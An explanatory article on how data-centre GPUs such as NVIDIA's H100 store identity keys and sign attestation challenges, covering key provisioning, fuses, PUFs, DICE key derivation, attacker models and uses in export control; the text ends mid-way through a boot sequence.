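# How data-centre GPUs store secret keys and sign attestation challenges

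## What it means for a GPU to prove its identity

A data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) performs thousands of calculations at once, and companies install these chips in large numbers to train and run AI models. NVIDIA's H100, part of the Hopper generation, and its successors also contain a small security subsystem that holds a secret key. The subsystem uses this key to sign statements that identify the chip and the firmware it has loaded (the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware). This procedure, called remote attestation, lets a distant party decide how far to trust a machine that somebody else controls.

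A hospital might rent a GPU from a cloud company to run a model over patient records. Before sending the records, the hospital wants to know that a genuine H100 running trustworthy firmware will process them. But every message between the hospital and the GPU passes through the cloud company's server, whose administrator can read, alter, delay or invent messages.

### Why a serial number is not enough

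A GPU proves its identity using ordinary cryptography. A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A measurement is a chip's record of the hash of its firmware or settings. A key pair consists of a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have; working out the private key from the public one is infeasible. A signature is a value that the holder computes from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and it will fit no other message. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular person or device. Certificates form chains from the maker's root certificate down to the key in one chip.

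Suppose the hospital's software asks the GPU for its serial number. The administrator can write a program that returns a number copied from a real chip's label, even if the server has no GPU. A signed reply is harder to forge, but the administrator can record one from a genuine chip on Monday, load old and faulty firmware on Tuesday, and send the recording. To prevent this, the software sends a challenge, or nonce, which is a fresh random number that the device must include in what it signs.

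1. The hospital's software generates a challenge and keeps a copy.
2. It sends the challenge through the server to the GPU.
3. The GPU joins the challenge to its measurements, signs the whole with a private key that only this chip holds, and returns the signed report with its certificates.
4. The software checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA's root certificate, that the signature fits the public key in the last certificate, that the report contains the challenge from step 1, and that the measurements match sound firmware.

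Monday's recording now fails because it contains Monday's challenge. If the administrator pastes the new challenge into the old report, the signature no longer matches. The administrator could still try to guess future challenges and have the GPU sign them while it is uncompromised. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an NVIDIA white paper, specifies a random challenge of at least 128 bits. A 128-bit challenge has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so an administrator with a billion signed replies would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ of holding one that answers the next challenge.

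The challenge establishes only when the signature was made. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general description of attestation, that a device may have collected the signed values long before it signed them, for instance at boot. So if an attacker takes over running firmware without changing anything that the chip measures again, the next report will look as good as the last.

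### Who checks, who vouches and who decides

Birkholz and colleagues separate several roles in attestation. The attester is the device that produces the signed report. A verifier checks the report's signature, certificates and measurements. A relying party, here the hospital, uses the verifier's result to decide whether to send the records. The maker is both the endorser, which certifies that the device's key sits in genuine hardware, and the reference value provider, which publishes the measurements that a sound device should report.

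NVIDIA fills several of these roles. It makes the GPU, certifies the key and publishes the reference values, and Nertney names NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service as the main way to check reports. A hospital that uses the service therefore relies on NVIDIA at every step. Customers can run the verifier themselves, but they risk using an out-of-date list of withdrawn certificates and still depend on NVIDIA's root certificate.

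A valid certificate chain may show only that some genuine H100 signed the report, when the relying party needs to know that a particular H100 did. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. To identify a particular device, the verifier needs something specific to it, such as its public key or a serial number covered by a trustworthy signature. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, recommends that cloud customers check serial numbers to confirm that they have the physical machine they were promised. It adds that the verifier must be able to grant or withhold something. A failed check offers no protection if it is only recorded in a log that nobody reads.

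All of this assumes that the part of the GPU that measures and signs works correctly. That part is the root of trust. No deeper component exists to check it, so the verifier has only the maker's word. NIST's *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, draws the consequence that such components must be secure by design. The ISO/IEC standard for the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many PCs, divides the work into three jobs:

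- Storage: keeping keys and recorded measurements where other software cannot read or overwrite them.
- Measurement: hashing each piece of firmware before it runs.
- Reporting: signing the recorded measurements for an outside party.

Separate hardware does these jobs because attackers often target system software first, and the Trusted Computing Group's *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?* therefore puts the keys where that software can't reach them. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well a particular GPU does the three jobs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together a coherent picture of NVIDIA's system before testing it.

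### Two uses with different suspects

NVIDIA built attestation into its GPUs for confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is working on it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that the server's operator should be unable to read or alter the code and data in a customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on the operator's server), and that a device attached to the server's data lines should capture nothing useful. The potential attacker is the operator, or an intruder with the operator's powers. The customer wants a truthful report and can switch to another provider if it does not get one.

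Governments are also considering using attestation to help check where exported chips are. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls it indisputable that chips still reach unauthorised countries. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 chips from a reseller and put them in a Malaysian data centre for inspectors to see, before the chips went on to China. If a chip can sign a challenge, its identity could in principle be checked after the inspectors leave, and location checks build on that ability.

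Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to deal with such smuggling (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require exported chips to have a mechanism for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). On-site audits would count as such a mechanism, so the bill would not by itself require chips to sign challenges. In November 2026, the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

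Treaty verification resembles export enforcement. Two states that agreed to limit AI training might use signed reports from each other's chips to check compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes confidential computing and tamper-proofing as helpful but not essential for such checks. It lists Huawei, NVIDIA, Google and Graphcore among the chip designers that have built or announced some version of confidential computing. Huawei's inclusion matters because a treaty between the United States and China would have to cover Chinese chips too.

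In both of these government uses, the suspected adversary is the chip's owner. A cloud operator also has physical possession of the server, but it could lose paying customers if it tampered with the hardware. A smuggler or a state in breach of a treaty can keep the chip for years and destroy several others while learning how to take it apart, and there may be nobody on site who wants the attestation report to be accurate.

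Attackers also differ in how many keys they need. A dishonest cloud operator might use one stolen key to run a fake GPU that deceives many customers. A smuggler with 2,400 missing chips would need a key for each, if the regulator knows which chips were sold and sends a challenge to every one.

### A ladder of attackers

Whether a GPU's key is safe depends on who is trying to get it. The table lists attackers roughly in order of how much access they have, from least to most.

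| Attacker | What the attacker has | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Remote user | An account or a network connection | Programs and requests that exploit software flaws |
| Administrator of the host | Control of the server's software and of all traffic to the GPU | Replaying messages, loading old firmware with known flaws |
| Person with the server and cheap tools | Physical possession and equipment on general sale | Recording data lines, measuring power use, disturbing the voltage |
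| Well-equipped laboratory | Chips to sacrifice and specialist instruments | Opening the package, probing or rewiring the circuits |
| State or insider at the maker | Legal power over a company, or a position inside it | Stealing the maker's keys, planting a back door in the design |

Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA's design should withstand software attacks, replays, a return to older software and "basic" physical attacks, but they exclude "sophisticated" physical attacks. Their example of the basic kind is an interposer, a device that sits between two components and records what passes. The design is therefore meant to stop the remote user and the administrator, and some of what a person with cheap tools can do. The price of the tools is a poor guide to which attacks the design covers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of proposals for regulating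 AI through its chips, judges that commercially available equipment is enough to attack small cryptographic circuits through their power use or with voltage glitches.

The exclusion may be tolerable for a cloud customer, but for export enforcement it leaves out much of what a determined owner would try. CNAS says more generally that designers of commercial security mechanisms do not usually plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

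Ansari argues that protection need not be absolute. A state's laboratory can open a chip and probe it, but doing so for thousands of chips individually is economically implausible, and the greater danger is a back door inserted during design or manufacture that spreads through a whole production run. On this view, the hardware should make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups. Against states, it should leave traces that inspectors can find later, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards do for nuclear material. The argument about scale seems right for a smuggler who must account for every chip, but much weaker for an attacker who needs only one key. Relying on traces also assumes that someone can examine the chip afterwards, which a treaty can provide for but a smuggler will not allow.

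A government could also compel a cloud provider to run compromised software, a scenario the Trusted Computing Group considers. The signed hash would then correctly identify the compromised version, but the customer could not tell from the hash that the software was compromised unless someone independent had examined that software.

### Extraction and forgery

Extraction means that the secret leaves the chip. An attacker who has read out the private key, or the stored value from which the chip derives it, can copy it to an ordinary computer and use that computer to answer any fresh challenge under the GPU's identity. The signature will be valid, so none of the checks in step 4 will reject it. Birkholz and colleagues call the confidentiality of the signing key vital for this reason, and note that in many cases even the device's owner must be unable to extract the key.

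Forgery means that a verifier accepts a false claim. An attacker can do this by extracting the GPU's secret key, but can also forge a report without extracting it. A firmware flaw might let someone make the GPU sign measurements of firmware it is not running. Someone at the factory might get the maker to certify a key that the attacker controls, a danger that Birkholz and colleagues raise even for devices that generate their own keys internally. In a relay attack, the operator passes the challenge to a genuine GPU in another building and returns its answer.

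Each of these failures needs a different repair. If one chip's key leaks and someone notices, the maker can revoke that chip's certificate. If the firmware is faulty, the maker needs to update it and verifiers need to reject the old version. If the maker has certified an attacker's keys, every certificate from the same source is suspect until someone works out which ones are good. Better key storage doesn't prevent a relay attack, because the genuine chip still has its key and signs the challenge it receives.

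## Putting a unique secret into a chip and certifying it

A signature can identify one GPU only if that GPU holds a secret that no other chip has and nobody has copied. Every chip of a model leaves the production line with identical circuits, so the maker has to add the secret afterwards. The maker must then certify the matching public key and close the test connections through which someone could read the secret.

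NVIDIA has published only parts of its procedure. Much more is public about Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip designers can build into data-centre processors and GPUs. AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA have contributed to its specification. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use NVIDIA's own security processor instead, so the Caliptra sequence shows how a maker can install and certify a secret, but it isn't evidence of what NVIDIA does.

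### From blank chip to certified device

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* sets out the factory sequence, which a test machine drives from outside the chip:

1. The tester unlocks the blank chip and checks that its circuits work. It needs deep access to the circuits for this, so the chip holds no secret yet.
2. The tester writes several tokens into fuses. These work like passwords for later steps. After more tests, it moves the chip into its manufacturing state.
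3. The tester burns in the hashes of the keys that will authenticate firmware. It then calls a routine in Caliptra's security core to write the device secret, a 512-bit value, into its own group of fuses.
4. The core derives a key pair from the secret and exports a certificate signing request, which is a message containing the public key. It attaches a tag that only the holder of a particular secret key can compute.
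5. The tester forwards the request to a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened machine that holds the certificate-signing key on an isolated factory network. The HSM checks the tag and signs a certificate for the chip's public key.
6. The tester moves the chip into its production state, which closes debug access.

Only the public key has to leave the chip. The certificate can be stored outside the chip's fuses, which saves space because fuses are bulky. An elliptic-curve signature takes 96 bytes, but one made with ML-DSA-87, a newer scheme designed to resist quantum computers, takes 4,627. Caliptra stores 96 bytes of certificate details in fuses and the signatures in ordinary storage.

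The chip also has to prevent later changes to the secret, even though a fuse bit can change only once, from 0 to 1. An owner who could still burn bits could work out the secret by burning one bit at a time and restarting the chip after each. The public key changes if the bit was 0 and stays the same if it was already 1. Repeating this for all 512 bits reveals the whole original secret, though it ruins the chip. Caliptra prevents this by storing a hash of each group of fuses. Writing the hash locks the group permanently, except that the chip can erase some groups at the end of its life.

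The lifecycle states control debug access, and they also advance in only one direction. A hardware block records the current state in fuses, so restarting the chip does not return it to an earlier state.

| State | Purpose | Debug access to the security core |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Blank chip | Closed |
| Test unlocked | Circuit tests, writing of tokens | Open |
| Test locked | Pause between tests | Closed |
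| Manufacturing | Writing the device secret, exporting the public key | Closed unless someone unlocks it |
| Production | Normal use | Closed unless someone presents a valid signature |
| Return to maker | Analysis of a faulty chip | Open |
| Scrap | Erasure of the secrets | Closed |

Caliptra took its lifecycle controller from OpenTitan, an earlier open-source root of trust. OpenTitan's test locks disable chips so they can be moved safely between manufacturing stages, according to Open Se Cura, a related open-source hardware project. A thief who stole a tray of locked chips would need the tokens to use their test functions.

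Two of the states in the table deserve some suspicion because they can reopen access to a chip. In the production state, fuses hold the hashes of up to eight public keys that authorise different levels of debugging, so anyone with the matching private keys can partly reopen chips already in use. Returning a chip for analysis also opens its core again. The Caliptra specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) requires the party responsible for a secret to remove, disable or protect it before the chip enters an insecure mode. A buyer should ask how the maker does this, since a debug lock is of little use if a repair technician can lift it while the secret is still readable.

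### Who could have kept a copy

A maker can generate the secret inside the chip or generate it elsewhere and inject it.

With on-chip generation, a random number generator in the chip produces the secret and a circuit writes it straight to the fuses. If the design works as described, no copy ever exists outside the chip, so the secret can't leak through the tester. Caliptra makes this possible by having the tester call a routine on the chip. But the maker then depends on the generator in every chip. A faulty generator could give thousands of GPUs guessable secrets, and the factory can't inspect the secrets to find out. A dishonest designer could also build in such a fault deliberately.

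With injection, an HSM generates the secret and sends it to the tester, which burns it into the chip. The maker needs only a few good generators and can test them thoroughly. However, the HSM's operator, the tester's software and anyone listening between the two may have been able to copy the secret. Deleting every copy afterwards solves the problem, but a buyer can't check that this was done by examining the chip.

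Some products need a copy of their secret kept outside the chip. The IRTF, the research counterpart of the Internet's main standards body, gives the SIM card as a common example of an identity that rests on a shared secret. The phone network must know the secret to check the card's answers. A GPU that signs with a private key doesn't need an outside copy, because the verifier uses the public key. For this kind of identity, the IRTF says the private key must stay under the strict control of a trusted part of the device.

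One company can write the secret and another can sign the certificate. Trippel, Munjal and colleagues describe three arrangements in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*. A cloud company that makes its own chips can do both jobs. If a cloud company orders chips from a vendor, the vendor writes the secret and the cloud company can certify the public key when the chips arrive. For chips sold on the open market, the vendor does both before shipping. Separate certification gives the buyer some protection against a dishonest or breached certificate issuer, but none against a vendor that copied the secrets.

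Caliptra partly addresses the risk that someone copies the factory secret. After delivery, the owner can burn up to 256 more random bits into the chip, and the chip can derive a second identity from the factory secret and these bits together. Someone who copied only the factory secret can't compute the second identity's key. This helps a cloud company that distrusts its supplier. It doesn't help an export regulator, who distrusts the owner and therefore wants to check the factory identity, which still depends only on the factory secret.

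CHIPS Alliance calls security during manufacturing critical but leaves it out of the Caliptra specification. This is reasonable for a chip design, but a chip can follow the specification exactly and still have a secret that somebody copied at the factory.

### How fuses hold a bit, and how makers hide it

An electronic fuse is a narrow conducting strip on the chip. To write a 1, the tester forces a large current through the strip, which moves material out of the narrow part and raises its resistance, often from around a hundred ohms to thousands. To read the bit, a sensing circuit passes a small current through the fuse and compares the resistance with a threshold.

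An antifuse starts as a thin insulating layer, usually the oxide in a transistor, that blocks current. A high voltage then punches a conducting path through the layer. This path is tiny and buried, so antifuses are generally harder to read under a microscope than fuses, which can show visible damage when blown. Both keep their bits without power for many years, and engineers often call both fuses.

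Permanence also makes a secret in plain fuses vulnerable. The secret stays at a fixed place in a regular grid even when the chip is off, so a laboratory with the right instruments may be able to read it. The sensing circuits also copy the bits into registers each time the chip starts. An attacker who can reach those registers through a debug port or firmware can read the secret without laboratory instruments.

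Makers can reduce the first danger by storing the secret in scrambled or encrypted form. Caliptra's fuses hold an obfuscated device secret, which the chip decodes with a key built into its logic. CHIPS Alliance lists the 256 owner-added bits as obfuscated too. An attacker who images the fuses must therefore also extract the key from the logic, and a factory worker who copies the fuse contents doesn't have the complete secret.

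Every chip of the same design contains the same logic key. Once someone has worked it out, by taking apart one chip or stealing the design files, the obfuscation no longer protects any of the others. The attacker must still read each chip's fuses separately. A smuggler who has to answer attestation challenges for 2,400 chips therefore still has nearly all the work to do, while an attacker who wants one working identity has only one chip's fuses left to read. CHIPS Alliance also recommends physically shielding the fuses, which makes reading each chip somewhat harder.

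A maker could instead encrypt the secret with a different key for each chip. That key must also be stored, and if it were put in another row of fuses, it would need the same protection as the secret.

### Deriving a secret from manufacturing differences

A physically unclonable function (PUF) supplies such a key without storing it. It turns tiny random differences between chips into a number. One common type uses SRAM, the fast memory found inside most chips. Each memory cell contains two amplifiers in a loop. When the power comes on, slight differences between their transistors tip the cell towards 0 or 1. Most cells settle on the same value nearly every time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip.

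Some cells are almost evenly balanced, though, and settle differently from one start to the next. A private key with even one wrong bit is useless, so the chip has to correct the errors. During enrolment, usually at the factory, it takes a first reading and computes helper data. It can keep this data in ordinary memory and uses it at each later start to recover the key.

XOR compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Suppose the chip needs to be able to recover a key bit of 1.

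- At enrolment, it repeats the bit five times to get 11111. Five cells happen to read 01101. The XOR of the two strings is 10010, which the chip stores as helper data.
- At a later start, the third cell flips and the reading is 01001. The chip XORs this with the helper data and gets 11011. Four of the five bits are 1, so it recovers a key bit of 1.

Five cells per key bit are too few. If each cell independently has a 10% chance of being read wrongly, three or more of the five will be wrong about 0.9% of the time, and a 256-bit key would be wrong on nearly nine out of ten starts. With 33 cells per key bit, the key fails on about six in ten million starts, but it needs 8,448 cells, or roughly one kilobyte of memory. Real designs use other error-correcting codes that need fewer cells.

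The helper data does not reveal the key if the cells are independent and equally likely to start at 0 or 1. But if most cells in a chip start at 1, the helper data for a group whose key bit is 1 will contain mostly zeros, and an attacker can make a good guess at that bit. Designers have to measure this bias and correct for it. They also need to stop attackers from altering the helper data and watching whether the key still works, since each success or failure can reveal a little more about the key.

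| | Secret in fuses | Key from an SRAM PUF |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure when powered off | The stored value remains; obfuscation makes it harder to use | No stored key; only the helper data remains |
| Reliability | Readings are stable if the tester burned the bits cleanly | Readings are noisy and need correction at every start |
| Ageing | Resistance can drift, so makers add spare margin or error correction | Cells shift with use, so the design must allow for more errors later |

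Ageing is the more difficult problem for a PUF. Holding one value for a long time wears some of a cell's transistors more than others, making the cell more likely to power up with the opposite value. Designers can slow this by storing the inverse of the cells' power-up pattern in them while the chip runs.

A PUF protects a key best while the chip is off. Once the chip has reconstructed the key, it holds the key in registers like any other, and an attacker may try to extract it there. A PUF also doesn't guarantee that nobody else has a copy. If the maker uses the PUF to encrypt an injected secret, whoever injected the secret may still have it. If a test command can output the raw cell pattern during enrolment, anyone who recorded the pattern can combine it with the helper data to compute the key, so the maker has to disable the command before shipping.

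Whole GPUs also differ measurably in timing. The method in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) identifies a GPU by these differences, so it needs no vendor key. However, any user's program can measure them, so they are not secret.

### Using a key that firmware cannot read

However the chip stores its secret, the most important access rule is that a cryptographic engine may use the secret but firmware may not read it. For example, firmware can make the engine sign a hash with the key in slot 3. Dedicated wires carry the key from its store to the engine, and the engine returns only the signature. Firmware has no address from which to load the key.

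The rule limits the damage from a software flaw. An attacker who takes over the firmware might still request false signatures while the access lasts, but can't copy the key, so it is still secret after the maker fixes the flaw. Without the rule, one flaw at any point in the chip's life could permanently expose the identity, because nobody can replace a secret locked into fuses at the factory.

CHIPS Alliance applies a demanding version of this test to Caliptra. The most valuable secrets, such as the device secret, should stay confidential even if an attacker fully controls all the changeable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own privileged firmware.

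OpenTitan protects its identity key partly by limiting how long software can hold it. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the hardware combines a root key with a constant that software cannot read, then gives early boot code a seed for the identity's private key. That code must wipe both the seed and the private key before it starts the next stage of software, but a mistake in it could still leak the private key. The factory also protects the root key by locking the fuses that contain it. According to OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide*, this lock also cuts off software's access to related seed material, so the factory must write all of that material first.

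### What NVIDIA says about the H100's identity

According to Nertney, NVIDIA gives each H100 its own 384-bit elliptic-curve key pair. It burns the private identity key into the GPU's fuses, keeps the public key and destroys "all copies" of the private key during manufacturing.

If there were copies to destroy, the key probably existed outside the GPU at some point, as it would with injection. However, the wording could also cover temporary copies inside the chip. In the 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur still refer to a key "fused onto the GPU" but no longer mention the copies. They cut the whole detailed section on attestation, so the omission is only weak evidence that the practice changed.

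A cloud customer may accept NVIDIA's assurance, since it has to trust the company for much else. Rival states would find it harder to accept. If the United States kept copies of the keys stored in its own chips, it could use an ordinary computer to send China valid signatures, and China could not detect this by inspecting the GPUs.

The certificates are better documented than the key. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, intercepted the certificates and reports that pass through NVIDIA's software on an H100 server. They found a chain of five certificates:

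| Certificate | What it vouches for | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's root key, which signs its own certificate | The driver supplies one, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |
| Model | An intermediate key for a GPU model, to judge by its name | NVIDIA's driver |
| Provisioner | The key that signs device certificates | NVIDIA's driver |
| Device identity | The identity key in one particular GPU | The GPU |
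| Attestation | The key that signs reports | The GPU |

The first four certificates can stay the same for the life of the GPU. The last covers a key that the GPU derives at boot, and the GPU signs this certificate with its device identity key. Because of the intermediate certificates, NVIDIA does not need to use its root key on the production line, where it would be more exposed.

The verifier can safely accept certificates from a driver that an attacker could have altered, because it has its own copy of the root certificate. If the attacker changes the model certificate, the root's signature no longer matches it, and the same check applies to every later certificate in the chain. For the same reason, the GPU's public key doesn't need secret storage. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) report in *Hopper Confidential Computing* that it is stored in a rewritable memory chip on the GPU board.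 An attacker who overwrites it only makes the GPU fail attestation.

NVIDIA also gives each GPU a device identifier, which a verifier can use to look up the GPU's certificate at the company's Device Identity Service. NVIDIA describes this as a public web service, so the verifier doesn't have to rely on the server's operator for the certificate.

### Switches, network cards and TPMs

NVIDIA gives more detail about other products in its AI servers. In the GB200 generation, a switch connects the GPUs in a rack, and several of its components sign their own measurements. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists three places where their identity keys are stored: security chips beside the components, roots of trust inside them, or a TPM. NVIDIA says that only the attesting parts hold these keys or can use them. This assurance is broader than the one about the H100, which was about copies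 that NVIDIA had destroyed, but it doesn't cover how the keys got there.

For the switch's TPM, NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) lists a root certificate, an intermediate kept at NVIDIA's headquarters, a separate issuer for each manufacturing site, and finally the key that signs the TPM's reports. If one site's issuer proved unreliable, NVIDIA could tell which devices it had certified. The TPM's own manufacturer also vouches for the hardware by certifying another key, which can only decrypt. In the usual TPM procedure, an issuer encrypts a random value to that key and checks whether the TPM can recover it, to confirm that the TPM is genuine before certifying the signing key.

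BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, has a chain of six certificates. According to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*, the first three come with the firmware image. NVIDIA writes the fourth into protected memory during production, and the card creates the last two at each boot. Customers can add their own certificate chains in other slots, which would let a company mark its own cards. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) rules out attestation certificates from anyone but NVIDIA on the switch's external security chips.

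### What NVIDIA has not published about its GPUs

None of these documents establishes how an H100 got its secret. In its two white papers, NVIDIA does not say whether the GPU or an outside machine generates the identity key, which company operates the equipment that writes it, or how anyone confirms that copies have been destroyed. It also does not say whether the fuses hold the key in plain, obfuscated or encrypted form. NVIDIA does not mention a PUF, but that does not prove the GPU lacks one.

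It is also unclear which part of the GPU can use the key. Gu and colleagues conclude from NVIDIA's patents that only SEC2, one of several security processors in the GPU, can access it. But they note that NVIDIA said in a talk that the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) handles attestation, and they link the device identity certificate to the boot code of a third processor, the GSP. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the FSP, which starts from permanent memory, as the internal root of trust in Hopper and Blackwell, and gives SEC2 no role in secure boot.

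The choice between SEC2 and the FSP seems to matter for security, although Gu and colleagues argue that it doesn't because both lie inside the trusted boundary. The two processors run different firmware, and an outsider can't judge how easily a flaw could expose the key without knowing which code runs beside it. It would also help to know whether that code can read the key or only instruct an engine to use it, which NVIDIA hasn't explained in the white papers either.

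Public information about debug access has a similar gap. Nertney says that the H100 disables JTAG, a standard connection for testing a chip's internals, in confidential mode. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud add that the attestation report covers the fuses that enable debugging, so a verifier can reject a GPU with the wrong settings. This works for a cloud customer, who can insist on confidential mode before sending any data, but a smuggler can switch the mode off. Other locks may stop JTAG from reaching the identity key at all times, but NVIDIA's white papers don't describe them.

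Some fuses in some NVIDIA GPUs can still be written after sale. In an advisory about some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA explains that its diagnostic software can burn fuses in the field to switch off faulty memory channels. This changes the GPU's measurements and can make genuine hardware fail attestation. It does not suggest that anyone can alter the identity key, which could sit in a separate, locked group of fuses, as Caliptra's secret does.

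Some of the detail missing from the white papers may be available elsewhere. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that the H100 has passed validation at the second of four levels of FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic hardware and software. Each validated product has a public security policy, which normally lists its keys and describes how it generates, stores and erases them. The H100's policy could show how the chip handles a key once it is inside, but not whether a copy remained at the factory.

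## From the stored secret to the signing key at boot

Chip makers have the GPU derive its signing key at each start from the stored factory secret and the hash of its firmware. If the GPU instead signed every report directly with the secret, all versions of its firmware would use the same key. A flaw that exposed the key in one version would permanently compromise the chip's identity, because an update can replace the firmware but not the secret. Because changed firmware produces a different derived key, a key stolen through a firmware flaw becomes mostly useless once the maker fixes the flaw.

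### Refusing firmware and recording it

A chip first runs code from its boot ROM, a small memory whose contents are fixed in the silicon at the factory. This code loads the first piece of changeable firmware, which loads the second, and so on.

In secure boot, each piece of firmware checks the maker's signature on the next piece and runs it only if the signature is valid. In measured boot, each piece hashes the next one, records the hash where later firmware can't alter it, and runs the next piece whatever the hash is.

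Secure boot keeps an administrator's home-made firmware off the GPU, but a distant hospital can't see what the GPU accepted or refused. Secure boot also accepts old firmware with known flaws, because the maker's signature on it is still valid. Some chips therefore add rollback protection. Such a chip runs only firmware whose version number is above a value in its secure memory, according to *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study of how to build verification hardware into AI chips. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's boot code reads this value from a 128-bit group of fuses, but another fuse can switch the check off.

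With measured boot alone, the chip would accurately record the administrator's firmware, and a careful hospital would withhold its data. But the firmware would already be running on the security processor, where it could attack the hardware that holds the keys. Attestation therefore needs secure boot to keep hostile code away from the keys, and measured boot to show the verifier which of many signed versions the chip ran.

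The record has to cover settings as well as code, because some settings can expose data even when the firmware is sound. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, version 2.1, gives the example of debug access, which can let an operator read any customer's unencrypted data in the chip's registers.

### A new key for each firmware version

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, makes the measurement part of the key. Call the device secret S₀, the first two pieces of changeable firmware F₁ and F₂, and the hash function H. The chip computes:

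S₁ = KDF(S₀, H(F₁))

S₂ = KDF(S₁, H(F₂))

A key derivation function (KDF) combines a secret with another input and returns a value that looks random. The same inputs always give the same result, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret from the result. Caliptra's KDF uses HMAC, a hash computed with a secret key.

At each handover, the running code derives the next secret and uses it as the seed for a new key pair. It signs a certificate that contains the new public key and the hash of the next piece of firmware. Then it erases its own secret or blocks access to it, and starts that firmware. The last private key in the series is the attestation key, which signs reports.

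Take a GPU with only one piece of changeable firmware. The values in this table are invented, and much shorter than real ones.

| | Running version 1 | Running version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Device secret, S₀ | 7c41 | 7c41 |
| Firmware hash, H(F₁) | a90e | 15d3 |
| Derived secret, S₁ | e2b8 | 40f7 |
| Attestation key pair | Pair A | Pair B |
| Hash in the certificate | a90e | 15d3 |

Suppose an attacker finds a flaw in version 1 and copies the derived secret e2b8. The maker releases version 2, and after a restart the GPU derives 40f7 instead. The attacker knows how the KDF works and can download and hash version 2, but also needs the device secret, 7c41, to compute 40f7. The boot ROM locked that value before version 1 started. With four-digit values, the attacker could try all 65,536 possible device secrets until one produced e2b8, but Caliptra's device secret is 512 bits long, which makes the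 possibilities too numerous to try.

After the patch, the attacker can still sign with pair A's private key, and that key's certificate is still valid. But the certificate contains a90e, so a verifier that has stopped accepting version 1 will reject it. The attacker can't make a certificate that links pair A to version 2's hash, because only the boot ROM can use the key that signs these certificates. An owner who reloads version 1 gets e2b8 and pair A back, because the inputs are the same again. Trust therefore returns only after the maker fixes the firmware and verifiers remove the old hash from their lists.

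If a flaw in F₁ leaks S₁, the maker must replace F₁. Replacing only F₂ would not protect the new S₂, because the attacker could compute it from S₁ and the hash of the new F₂.

The attestation key changes with the firmware, so a verifier can't use it to recognise the same GPU over several years. The verifier needs the device identity certificate, which stays the same.

### When the flaw is in the permanent code

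Re-keying can't repair a flaw in the boot ROM. If the flaw leaks S₀, the attacker can compute the correct key for every future firmware version as soon as the maker publishes that version. A flaw can also do damage without leaking a secret if it makes the ROM measure one piece of code and run another.

Caliptra had a flaw of the second kind. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), a vulnerability notice published that August, the boot ROM checks new firmware during an update and then loads it into the memory from which it will run. Versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 let another processor on the chip choose where the firmware is stored between the check and the load. An attacker who controls that processor can alter the firmware after the check. Attestation then reports the hash of the original firmware, and a key derived from that hash would be the same as the original's.

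Version 2.1.2 of the ROM does not have the flaw, but a chip made with an earlier version has it permanently. The best remaining protection for such a chip is that the attack requires compromised firmware on the other processor. The Caliptra project rates the flaw 5.6 out of 10 for severity, and NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists no score of its own.

OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) describes a flaw, published in June 2026, in Caliptra's changeable runtime firmware. The firmware misread the result of an internal check, so it could accept an unverified update for the same neighbouring processor. This flaw has a higher severity score, 7.2, but a maker can remove it with an ordinary update. If it is left unpatched, an attacker might in principle use it to gain the foothold that the permanent August flaw requires.

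### How a Hopper or Blackwell GPU starts

NVIDIA's boot sequence uses several small processors inside the GPU and, on some boards, a separate security chip. The driver, the software that the server's operating system uses to control the GPU, also takes part.

1. The separate chip, if there is one, checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP).
2. The FSP starts from its own boot ROM when the power comes on, without waiting for the server's CPU. It checks the same firmware again and runs it.
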